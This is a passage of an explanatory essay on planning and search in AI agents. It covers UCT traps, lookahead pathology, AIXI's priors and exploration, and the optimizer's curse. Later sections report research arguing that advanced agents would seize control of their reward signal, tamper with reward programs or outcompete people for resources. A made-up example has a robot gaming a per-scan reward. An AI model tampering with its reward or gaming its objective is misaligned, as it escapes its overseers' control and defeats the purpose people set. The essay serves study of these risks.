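Games against an opponent add another difficulty, because a move can look good against almost every reply and lose to one. Conventional chess programs use minimax search, which assumes that each side will choose its best move, so a single winning reply is enough to reject a move. UCT instead averages the results of its simulations. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, one that wins by force and 29 that lose. After the search has tried each reply once, the move's average score is about 0.97 out of 1. Further simulations will gradually shift towards the winning reply, but only if the search scores it as a win for the opponent. If the opponent must find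 two exact moves in a row, each out of 30, a random playout will find both only about once in 900 attempts.

In 2010, Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman called such positions traps and found that shallow ones are common in chess, even in grandmaster games. UCT often missed traps that minimax search found easily. Traps are much rarer in Go, which may be why UCT succeeded there first. AlphaZero's later success at chess shows that a learned value function and policy prior can make up for much of this weakness. However, Go programs have missed simple losing lines in unusual positions even with very large search budgets.

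Searching further ahead can lead to worse moves. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and other researchers found artificial games in which this happens with minimax search, and the problem is known as lookahead pathology. For example, suppose all ten of a player's moves lose, but the evaluation wrongly rates a lost position as won 10 per cent of the time. Evaluating the player's current position directly gives a 10 per cent chance of error. If the errors are independent, searching one move deeper raises that chance to 65 per cent, because the search rates the current position as won whenever at least one of the ten moves looks like a win.

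The opposite error becomes rarer, since a player with several winning moves is unlikely to misjudge them all. Whether deeper search helps overall depends on the game. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises later work by Nau and colleagues, who found the problem worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with only a few possible values. It is not widespread in real games, but it occurs in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah. The paper reports that UCT is susceptible to the same problem in a range of artificial games.

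Maze scores in Hamrick and colleagues' study fell at the largest search budget, possibly for a related reason. In an unfamiliar setting, a larger budget does not necessarily bring a planner closer to the best plan.

### How much extra search has helped in practice

Andy Jones measured the value of search in 2021 by training AlphaZero-style agents of many sizes to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He found that an agent with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well by searching about 15 times as much, except where the stronger-trained agent was already hardly searching at all. This ratio comes from a game the agents had trained on, and it could be quite different where the value function is unreliable.

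Recent work has extended this kind of planning to agents built on large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. An agent that edits customer records or books flights cannot safely try several plans on the live system. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) had agents simulate up to 16 candidate plans, choose one, and carry out only that one. They compared two ways of predicting how the system would respond. In one, a language model predicted the response from a fixed description. In the other, it could first look up relevant information in the real system without changing anything. The table gives the average success rate across three language models and eight groups of tasks.

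| Prediction method | 1 candidate plan | 16 candidate plans |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed description | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| After looking things up | 48.2% | 67.0% |

One plan with the better predictions succeeded more than twice as often as the best of 16 with the poorer ones. The extra candidates removed 36 per cent of the failures with the better predictions, but only 11 per cent with the poorer ones. Li and colleagues conclude that more candidates help little when the agent uses inaccurate predictions to choose among them. Looking things up need not take more computation. On a sample of office tasks, the better method used about as much as the others or less.

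In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested search on a job where trying out a plan is slow rather than dangerous. Their agent wrote programs for machine-learning competitions, and each program could take hours to run. They trained a small language model to predict what a program would print, including error messages and scores. At each step, the agent wrote four programs, compared their predicted results, and ran one. With 12 hours per task, the best of five search rules averaged 52.1 on a percentile scale of competition results, compared with 45.4 for an agent that ran every program it wrote. The difference of 6.7 has a standard error of 2.5. Two of the other rules gained about 2 points, which chance could explain.

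The most successful rule, like UCT, added a bonus for programs with uncertain outcomes. In a separate comparison, the bonus raised the average from 38.6 to 45.4, apparently because always choosing the program with the best predicted score discards good programs whose scores the model predicts too low.

The prediction model had trained on all 17 competitions in these tests. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9 per cent of new programs in those competitions, but for only 53.3 per cent in three competitions left out of its training. Ko and colleagues did not report whether search still helped in those three. Li and colleagues' results suggest it would help less.

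### Search as a penalised departure from habit

With AlphaZero's kind of search, an observer can calculate roughly how far a given budget will move the planner from its policy prior. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the search approximately solves a problem with two opposing parts. It tries to maximise expected value, and it pays a penalty for departing from the prior. In the notation of the first section, the share of visits that each action receives approaches

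$$\bar\pi=\arg\max_{y}\left[\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda_N\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}\right],\qquad \lambda_N=c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

Here *y* stands for any way of dividing the visits among the actions, *N* is the number of simulations, |*A*| is the number of actions and *c* is the exploration constant. The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the division of visits differs from the prior. It is zero when the two match, and it grows as the search takes visits away from actions that the prior favours. The factor λ sets the weight of this penalty and falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, so running a hundred times as many simulations reduces the weight to about a tenth.

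The solution has a simple form:

$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N P(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)}$$

where α is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that this is the division of visits at which every action has the same selection score. That explains why the search approaches it, since each visit shrinks the bonus of the highest-scoring action and so tends to even out the scores.

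Suppose the warehouse robot plans this way with *c* = 1.25 and has three actions at a stack of pallets. The values are made up and stay the same at both budgets.

| Action | Value | Policy prior | Share of visits, 25 simulations | Share of visits, 2,500 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive round the pallets | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Take another aisle | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Push the pallets aside | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.78 |

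The weight of the penalty is 0.223 at 25 simulations and 0.025 at 2,500. Switching from the prior to the visits in the last column would raise the expected value by 0.079. The penalty for that switch would be 0.280 at 25 simulations, far more than the gain, but only 0.031 at 2,500, where the switch is worthwhile. If the robot takes the action with the most visits, it drives round the pallets at 25 simulations and pushes them at 2,500, although its goal and its estimates of the three actions are the same in both cases.

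The calculation uses the true value of each action from the start, but a real search has to try an action to estimate its value. If an untried action starts with a value of 0, as in the earlier PUCT example, this robot will not simulate pushing until about the hundredth simulation. With a budget of 25, pushing therefore gets no visits, rather than the 9 per cent in the table. This means the formula understates how closely a small search follows its prior. Once the value estimates have settled, the formula is quite accurate. Grill and colleagues derive a bound on the remaining error that is below 0.001 for three actions and 2,500 simulations.

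Grill and colleagues also built a version of AlphaZero that acts on the exact solution instead of the visit counts, so a good action found late in the search affects its choice immediately. This version outperformed the original, especially with few simulations. Someone who knows only the search budget could therefore misjudge how readily such a planner departs from its prior.

The exploration constant also affects what the search finds. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out that, at a fixed budget, a very large constant makes the search reproduce its prior, while a constant near zero makes it choose the action with the highest estimated value. The researchers train the prior on human games and set the constant so that the program plays well but still like a person.

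UCT has no policy prior, but Grill and colleagues show that it follows the same pattern with a different measure of distance. It penalizes departures from an equal division of visits among all actions, and this penalty also fades as the number of simulations increases. With a small budget, UCT therefore spreads its visits widely, whereas AlphaZero concentrates them on familiar actions.

### Whether limited search keeps an agent close to its prior

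People discussing AI risk online have disagreed about whether planning agents will stray far from their training. One side argued that because computing time costs money, an agent will run only as many simulations as it needs to perform well and will stay fairly close to its policy prior. The other side agreed that an agent will search only while doing so is worthwhile, but argued that this doesn't limit how far it will stray. They reasoned that if an unusual action might be worth much more than the usual one, further search is worthwhile and a capable agent will do it.

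The penalty formula supports the second side on whether the limit is fixed. Since λ keeps falling as the simulations increase, a good enough reason to depart from the prior will eventually outweigh any penalty. How soon this happens depends on how much is at stake. In the pallet example, going from 25 to 2,500 simulations changes the robot's choice from an action worth 0.50 to one worth 0.60. The extra 2,475 simulations are worth running if the computation each one uses is worth less than about 0.00004 on the same scale. If the delivery were a hundred times as valuable, this threshold would be a hundred times as high.

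But the robot does not know in advance that pushing is worth 0.60. Suppose it stops searching when the last 25 simulations have not changed its choice. It will stop after 50 simulations without having tried pushing, and drive round the pallets as usual. Such a rule can keep an agent close to its prior even when more search would have led to a better choice. So the first side may be right about many real agents, because an agent has to decide whether to keep searching based on what it has found so far.

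Training makes it harder to say what counts as close. AlphaZero's network learns from its own searches, so a small departure at each decision can add up to an enormous one over millions of games. Someone who had seen only the untrained network would know almost nothing about how the finished program plays. The first side's claim makes more sense for an agent whose training has ended.

Even then, it is most plausible in familiar situations. For example, MuZero's prior already contained most of what search would find on the tasks it had trained on. In a new building, the warehouse robot's prior may be a poor guide, so searching can help more. If its value function still works there, a robot that searches until more search isn't worth the computation will search longer and depart further from its habits than it did in the old building.

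A small departure in probability can also have large consequences. Pushing the pallets has a prior of one in twenty, so the robot's designers might have occasionally seen it in simulated runs and not worried about it. If glass is stacked behind the pallets, that action matters more than all the robot's other choices that day.

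## Checking what AIXI believes about actions it has never taken

AIXI's search has no limit, so it always finds the plan it rates highest. Its ratings can still be wrong, because they depend on its prior and its history, and the history contains only the results of actions it has taken. To predict what AIXI will do in a new situation, an observer therefore needs to know what it believes about actions it has never taken.

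### What experience can correct

The main theorem about AIXI's learning concerns on-policy predictions, which are predictions about the actions an agent in fact takes. Let π be AIXI's own way of choosing actions, ξ the weighted mixture of all the environments it considers, and μ the true environment. *V* is the expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, given the history *h* before step *t*. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, restate a result from Hutter's 2005 book:

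$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

As long as AIXI follows π and the mixture gives the true environment some weight, the reward AIXI expects from its own behaviour converges with probability 1 to the reward it can really expect. The theorem doesn't cover off-policy predictions, which concern actions AIXI does not take.

Observations can't test AIXI's beliefs about actions it doesn't take, because they never change the relative weights of environments that differ only in what those actions would do. In 2003, Hutter took the convergence of AIXI's predictions as a sign that it could behave optimally in any computable environment. That would follow only if AIXI also tried enough actions.

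Suppose AIXI controls the warehouse robot and knows that driving round the pallets gives a reward of 0.5 at every step for ever. It has never pushed them. Under one hypothesis, with weight *w*, pushing brings down the shelves and the robot earns 0 at every step for ever. Under the other, with weight 1 − *w*, pushing opens a short cut that earns 1 at every step for ever. The expected reward from pushing is therefore 1 − *w* per step, so AIXI tries it only if *w* is below 0.5.

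If *w* is 0.6, pushing is worth 0.4 and the robot drives round. Both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.5 for driving round, so *w* is still 0.6 after a million trips. If the short cut is safe, the robot forgoes half the available reward for ever, even though all its predictions about its own route are correct.

This depends on the mistake being permanent. If the robot could go back to its old route after a bad result, it would lose only one step's reward by testing. With each step's reward weighted at 0.99 times the previous step's, AIXI would then push whenever *w* is below about 0.99. Experience is therefore least likely to correct beliefs about traps, which are states from which the agent can never regain the reward it could have had.

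An observer cannot infer *w* from the robot's record either. Robots with *w* at 0.6 and at 0.95 behave identically while the usual route is worth 0.5. If a new layout lowers the route's value to 0.3, the robot with *w* at 0.6 pushes the pallets, because it values pushing at 0.4. The other robot keeps driving round them.

AIXI gets *w* from the lengths of programs. Suppose only two programs matter, and the one in which pushing ends badly is one bit shorter. Then *w* is two thirds and AIXI never pushes. If that program is one bit longer instead, *w* is one third and AIXI pushes immediately. Peter Sunehag and Hutter noted in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) that Bayesian agents can fall short even with finitely many deterministic environments, so the problem does not come from the enormous number of environments AIXI considers.

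AIXI may also give up on an action after testing it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a simplified AIXI with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that tests the uncertain action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never testing it, so the agent explores early on. If it tests the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another test then has a value of at most about 0.46, so the agent never tests the action again and won't find out if it starts giving 1 at step 150.

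### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and observations. For any policy π that a computer can carry out, however foolish, and any number ε above zero, they prove that there is a universal prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI's only best action is the one π prescribes. This holds as long as AIXI has followed π so far and π's expected future reward, under an ordinary universal prior, is above ε.

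The proof constructs such a prior in four steps.

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and pays 0 for ever once it departs from π.
2. Give ν a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2. Every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ, so the new mixture still counts as universal.
3. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same things, so the evidence never changes the ratio of their weights. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
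4. Following π is worth more than ε under both parts. Departing from it is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so at most ε/(1 + ε) overall, which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π.

With ε at 0.01, AIXI is about 99 per cent sure that any departure from its routine ends all reward. Suppose the routine is to drive in circles, which earns the robot 0.02 per step. The robot will keep circling even if delivering parcels would earn 0.9, because it expects any departure to earn less than 0.01. It may leave the routine only if the expected reward from circling falls to 0.01 or less.

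The same construction works on simple tasks. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI that gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right, this AIXI does worse than random guessing. The prior does not affect an AIXI that considers only the next reward on this task, because the punishment it predicts lies further in the future.

They also found a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between all actions. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* steps, they designed a universal machine that scrambles the agent's actions with *m* random bits before passing them to the environment. AIXI then expects the same results whatever it does, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

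### What is left of AIXI's claim to optimality

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score only if the agent and the measure use the same universal machine, though *From AGI to ASI* still presents AIXI as the measure's upper bound. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They also showed that on some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

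AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property when the environments include all the computable ones, because for any policy, some environment rewards it and punishes its rivals. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), finds no remaining optimality result for AIXI that is both objective and nontrivial, but allows that new arguments could provide one.

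Leike and Hutter agree that their universal machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the weights do not converge.

Another proposal is to allow only machines that can run a reference machine's programs with few extra bits, and vice versa. This leaves open which reference machine to use, and it may not exclude simple dogmas. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. For the ordinary machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the bound on extra bits includes the length of a program for π, which is small for a rule like "never push anything".

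Extra bits do less harm when an agent only predicts. A badly chosen machine then causes a limited number of additional errors, because the agent sees each error and corrects its weights. But a few extra bits can prevent an agent that acts from ever taking the action that would reveal the error.

The problem disappears in some restricted classes of environment. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian agents become optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can get from any state to any other, if they plan further and further ahead as time goes on. A warehouse containing glass isn't ergodic, because an agent that breaks the glass can't return to the state in which it was intact.

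The agent's refusal to explore may also be sensible. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that more exploration is not worth the risk. If the robot believes that pushing would destroy it with probability 0.6, not pushing is its best choice.

### The cost of exploring enough

An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it is in. In the strong version, its shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only its average shortfall over time has to do so, so the agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes if they become rare enough.

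Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment, whichever computable way of discounting rewards is used. In their example, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". In a second environment, which looks the same until then, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so it never finds out which environment it is in. Lattimore and Hutter found weakly optimal agents for some kinds of discounting, but none that are both deterministic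 and computable, because an environment could calculate such an agent's next action and reward it only for doing something else.

Choosing at random can help. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues studied an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. They proved that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, which they call optimality in mean. They also gave an example in which the agent is not strongly optimal, because it keeps repeating a test that loses reward, though less and less often.

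When *w* is 0.6, this agent has a 40 per cent chance at each draw of acting as if pushing were safe, so it will almost certainly push within ten draws. It then has a 60 per cent chance of losing all future reward, so pushing is worth 0.4, compared with the 0.5 AIXI gets by leaving the pallets alone.

An agent can lose a lot of reward by exploring, even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a choice among many slot machines. Suppose one machine always pays 0.999, and exactly one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 plays, a Bayesian agent that sticks to the safe machine gives up about 0.1 in total, while Thompson sampling gives up about 50.

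Two other agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore to gain information. The table compares how all four agents treat an action they doubt. Its entries for BayesExp and Inq draw on the survey by Cohen and colleagues.

| Agent | When it tries a doubtful action | Guarantee in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When its expected total reward is higher | Accurate predictions for its own actions |
| Thompson sampling | When the environment it has drawn favours the action | Optimal in mean |
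| BayesExp | When the information it expects exceeds a falling threshold | Weakly optimal |
| Inq | At random, more often when it expects more information | Strongly optimal, with standard discounting |

These guarantees are of little use for predicting behaviour over a realistic period. Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of several of these agents in small grid mazes where the agent had to find a tile that dispenses rewards. The AIXI version effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one larger maze it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one. Thompson sampling usually did worse than AIXI, despite its better guarantee. It picked a tile, walked there and waited, which is a slow way to search a maze, and it often picked tiles beyond its planning horizon of six steps.

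The guarantees also don't account for the damage that exploration can do. Once an agent is in a trap, every action is equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore all the traps, in case one contains hidden treasure.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Then, for any given event, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or become unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call an agent that can't destroy itself incapacitated, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find a way to do so.

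The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. If it stops trying one, there is a computable environment, consistent with its history, in which one more attempt would have brought maximum reward forever. If a course of action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts. A slightly weaker theorem covers weakly optimal agents.

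If an agent will learn the truth about every action, we should expect it to take dangerous ones. As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor.

### Whether an advanced planner would test its reward signal

An agent will usually not have tried interfering with its own reward either. Suppose a supervisor watches the warehouse on a camera and sends the robot a score between 0 and 1. The robot's reward may depend on whether the parcels reach the loading bay, or only on the number that arrives at its input, regardless of the source. Both hypotheses fit all the data as long as nobody has interfered with the signal.

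*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what the message is about. People may send a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute that conclusion. The agent therefore has an incentive to take control of the reward signal, a behaviour researchers call wireheading.

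The calculation used for the pallets also shows when testing is worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns the robot 0.8 per step and successful interference would earn 1 per step forever. A failed attempt earns nothing for one step, after which the robot goes back to work. The table gives the lowest weight on the signal hypothesis at which the robot would try interfering. Where the robot looks far ahead, the discount factor is again 0.99.

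| Situation | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| Looks far ahead, and failure costs one step | 0.04 |
| Considers only the next reward | 0.80 |
| Looks far ahead, and failure ends all reward | 0.80 |

Even a small suspicion is worth testing when the agent plans far ahead and the test would lose it little reward. This reverses the earlier result, in which the perceived risk of a trap stopped AIXI from testing the pallets. The argument holds only if the agent is trying to maximise the reward it receives, plans well ahead, and has some action that can reach the signal. The agent must also not begin with a strong bias against the signal hypothesis, and must expect to lose little reward if the test fails.

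*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines similar incentives in agents whose reward comes from a computer program. Such an agent may get more reward by altering the program or its output, for example by replacing the program with one that always returns the maximum. The paper compares this to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner stimulated the pleasure centres of rats' brains with electrodes. It finds no principled reason why an advanced learner couldn't see, as people can, that such exploits would raise the reward.

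The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a much stronger conclusion from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's work. Under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. The agent would have to try to control its reward and be able to win that competition. The researchers also discuss remedies, including short horizons, imitating people and risk aversion, and explain their concerns about each.

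### Whether trained agents come to resemble AIXI

AIXI maximises reward because it is defined to do so. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has objected that reward works differently in trained systems. It adjusts the network during training, but the finished network need not be trying to obtain it. A robot rewarded for deliveries during training might have learned to deliver parcels, and would then have no reason to interfere with its reward signal.

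The online essay *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* replies that developers increasingly reward systems for succeeding at long tasks and will probably keep training them while they work. A competent system could then detect how well it is doing, and developers might even tell it its rewards. The essay predicts that such a system will behave roughly like AIXI if it has been trained to get reward on many different tasks and generalises well. It also lists ways this could fail. For example, the system may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training, and the correlation may not hold later.

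A commenter on the essay objected that AIXI leaves out this problem, since its designer writes in the goal. The author replied that AIXI has to learn how the environment generates rewards, so a bad prior could give it a lasting false belief about that process. From the outside, the result could look much like an agent pursuing the wrong goal.

The debate continued in 2026, when AIXI Labs launched to study AI safety using variants of AIXI. Its founders believe that agents that learn continually from reward and plan far ahead converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They acknowledge that the claim needs a more rigorous argument and say they are unsure how close the resemblance would be.

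A critic replied that AIXI solves the wrong problem. Developers use reward as a signal to get behaviour they want, and a system that takes control of the signal is useless to them. They have settled on training language models on large amounts of text and then rewarding them on separate, limited tasks, partly because this makes the signal work fairly well. The critic expects developers to move to longer tasks only if the signal still works there. The critic added that people know they perceive the world only through their senses, yet still learn what others want.

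The point about people challenges the assumption about bias. A system that starts out nearly certain, as a person would be, that a score refers to the parcels may give the signal hypothesis less weight than the 0.04 in the table. But the critic's point about developers is weaker as a prediction of what a system will do, because a signal can work well for years only for lack of any opportunity for the system to interfere with it. The critic suggested studying a series of increasingly capable agents to see whether they get better at doing what people want and then suddenly start ignoring the signal. Nobody in the discussion offered such evidence.

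Turner's objection is weaker against planners that explicitly predict reward. MuZero selects actions by predicted reward, so if its model predicted a high reward for interfering with the score, its search would favour doing so. However, MuZero learned its predictions from games in which interference was impossible, so there is no reason to expect its predictions about interference to be sensible. For a learned policy that doesn't explicitly predict reward, it is still unclear whether reward is the goal.

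### AIXI's missing picture of itself

AIXI's equation puts the agent outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can change how the agent calculates. But a real warehouse robot's computer is inside its environment, and a falling shelf could crush it.

Leike and Hutter's version of AIXI allows environments that stop producing observations, which one could interpret as the agent's death. But AIXI can never have observed its own destruction, so its beliefs about what would cause it depend heavily on the prior. It also cannot consider that damage might make it choose badly afterwards, because the equation assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step.

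AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not itself computable. A world that contains AIXI, or a second AIXI, may therefore not be among its hypotheses. The convergence theorem requires the true environment to have some weight in the mixture. Otherwise, AIXI is not guaranteed to predict correctly even the results of actions it takes often.

Real planners are computable, but they face a similar difficulty. A robot's model can't contain a complete, step-by-step copy of the computer that runs it along with everything else in the warehouse.

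Self-AIXI, described earlier, learns to predict its own actions, but its environment is still separate from it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a framework for agents that are part of the world they predict, focusing on settings where several agents learn at once. Placing an agent inside its world would not by itself fix a dogmatic prior. For that, the paper suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, which brings back the risk of falling into traps.

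*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests that the missing self-model may matter less in practice than critics have claimed. AI systems have so far contributed to their own improvement mainly by speeding up ordinary software engineering, and the essay describes a planner using a black-box predictor as a fairly good model of modern systems. According to the essay, the omission could still matter a great deal in one case, where a trained system comes to see itself as part of the physical world, regards its rewards as just another physical process, and stops pursuing them.

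## Checking for errors that search will select

Practical planners rate plans with learned estimates, some too high and some too low. A planner that chooses the highest-rated plan tends to choose one whose rating is too high, because overestimated plans are more likely to be rated highest. If it chose plans at random, the errors would roughly cancel over many decisions.

### Why the best-rated plan is usually overrated

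Suppose the warehouse robot has one familiar plan, worth 1, which it rates almost exactly right. It also considers 100 unfamiliar plans, all worth 0. Its rating of each unfamiliar plan is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of these ratings fall between −1 and 1. On average, the highest of the 100 ratings is 2.5. The robot chooses the plan with that rating, expecting 2.5 times the value of the familiar plan, and gets 0.

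| Unfamiliar plans | Average of the highest rating | Chance that the robot takes one | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.5 | nearly 100% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | nearly 100% | 0 |

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the average of the largest of *n* such errors as

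$$\left(0.2069\,\ln\ln n+0.942\right)^4$$

The highest rating grows very slowly with the number of plans, reaching only about 4.9 for a million. The size of the individual errors matters more. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the best of 10,000 unfamiliar plans would score about 0.39, and the robot would keep to its familiar plan.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth 0 and the estimates of their worth have errors with a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest average estimate for any single option. It also relates the bias to overfitting,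 in which a model fits noise in its training data and does worse on new data.

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in their simulation. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the estimate for the chosen option exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first published. The chosen option is still the best one 73 per cent of the time.

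So a planner can overestimate a plan's reward and still choose well. If the 100 unfamiliar plans were all worth 1, the robot would still expect 2.5 more than it got, but it would lose nothing by trying one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among options tested in experiments, treats the overestimate and the reward lost by choosing badly as separate problems that need different corrections.

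In 2006, Smith and Winkler proposed adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods before comparing them. Suppose the robot knows that the true values of unfamiliar plans have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Since its errors have a standard deviation of 1, it should multiply each rating by 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. A rating of 2.5 becomes 0.5, and the familiar plan wins. AIXI makes this kind of adjustment automatically when it averages over environments, so a good prior would protect it. A learned planner would need to estimate the size of its errors on unfamiliar plans, where it has the least data.

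Real errors are also not independent, because all plans that push the same pallets share the robot's mistakes about pushing. If three quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all 100 plans, the highest rating averages 1.25 instead of 2.5. But comparing more plans doesn't cancel the common part. A robot that overrates pushing in general will, on most days, give its highest rating to a plan that involves pushing.

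### Telling the sources of error apart

Many planners that look a fixed number of steps ahead rate a plan τ with a formula like this one, which Chang and colleagues give for the planner TD-MPC2:

$$V(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{t}R(z_t,a_t)+\gamma^{N}Q\big(z_N,\pi(z_N)\big)$$

The model supplies the predicted states *z*, and *R* is the predicted reward for each step up to the horizon *N*. The value function *Q* estimates the reward after the horizon, assuming the agent then follows its learned policy π. The discount factor is γ. An error in any of these terms can make a bad plan rank first, but the resulting behaviour looks different in each case, as these made-up examples show.

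| Source of error | What the robot does | What its records show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pushes the pallets, expecting them to slide, and jams them against a shelf | The next observations differ from the predicted ones |
| Value function | Waits beside a new conveyor that it wrongly rates as a good place to be | The predicted states occur, but the later reward never comes |
| Stated reward | Scans one parcel all day, because the company rewards it for each scan | The predicted states and rewards both occur |

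A model error usually becomes apparent within a few steps, but a value-function error can stay hidden much longer because the robot replans at every step and the predicted reward is always just beyond its planning horizon.

Comparing predicted and received rewards won't reveal a mistake in the stated reward. The robot predicted a high reward for scanning the parcel and received it, so somebody has to look at the loading bay to find the mistake. Search makes such mistakes more serious because a plan that earns reward in a way the designers didn't intend may score higher than any plan that works as intended.

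### Model errors that build up

For years, most researchers blamed compounding error for the disappointing record of planners that use learned models. After the first step, the model predicts each step from its own previous prediction, so its mistakes accumulate. If a model misplaces the robot by 1 centimetre at each step and enlarges any existing error by 20 per cent, it is wrong by 3.6 centimetres after three steps and by nearly 1.9 metres after 20.

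An agent can plan fewer steps ahead where its model is inaccurate. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error accumulates around each state and sets its planning horizon accordingly. This agent learned more efficiently than both the model-based and model-free agents it was compared with.

*HaM-World* (2026) varied only the horizon in trained planners. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of them were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the usual six. Model error may not explain the whole drop, because the planner sampled the same number of plans at every horizon, and good long plans are harder to find by sampling, as in the chain example.

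Better one-step predictions don't reliably produce better plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at long-horizon planning. One possible reason is that a more accurate model separates actions more sharply in its ratings, which leads the search to choose extreme ones. But the versions also differed in how much recent history they used, and three versions are too few to tell which explanation is right. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to predict its observations, the model became slightly more accurate, but the agent behaved much the same.

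### The same search in two agents

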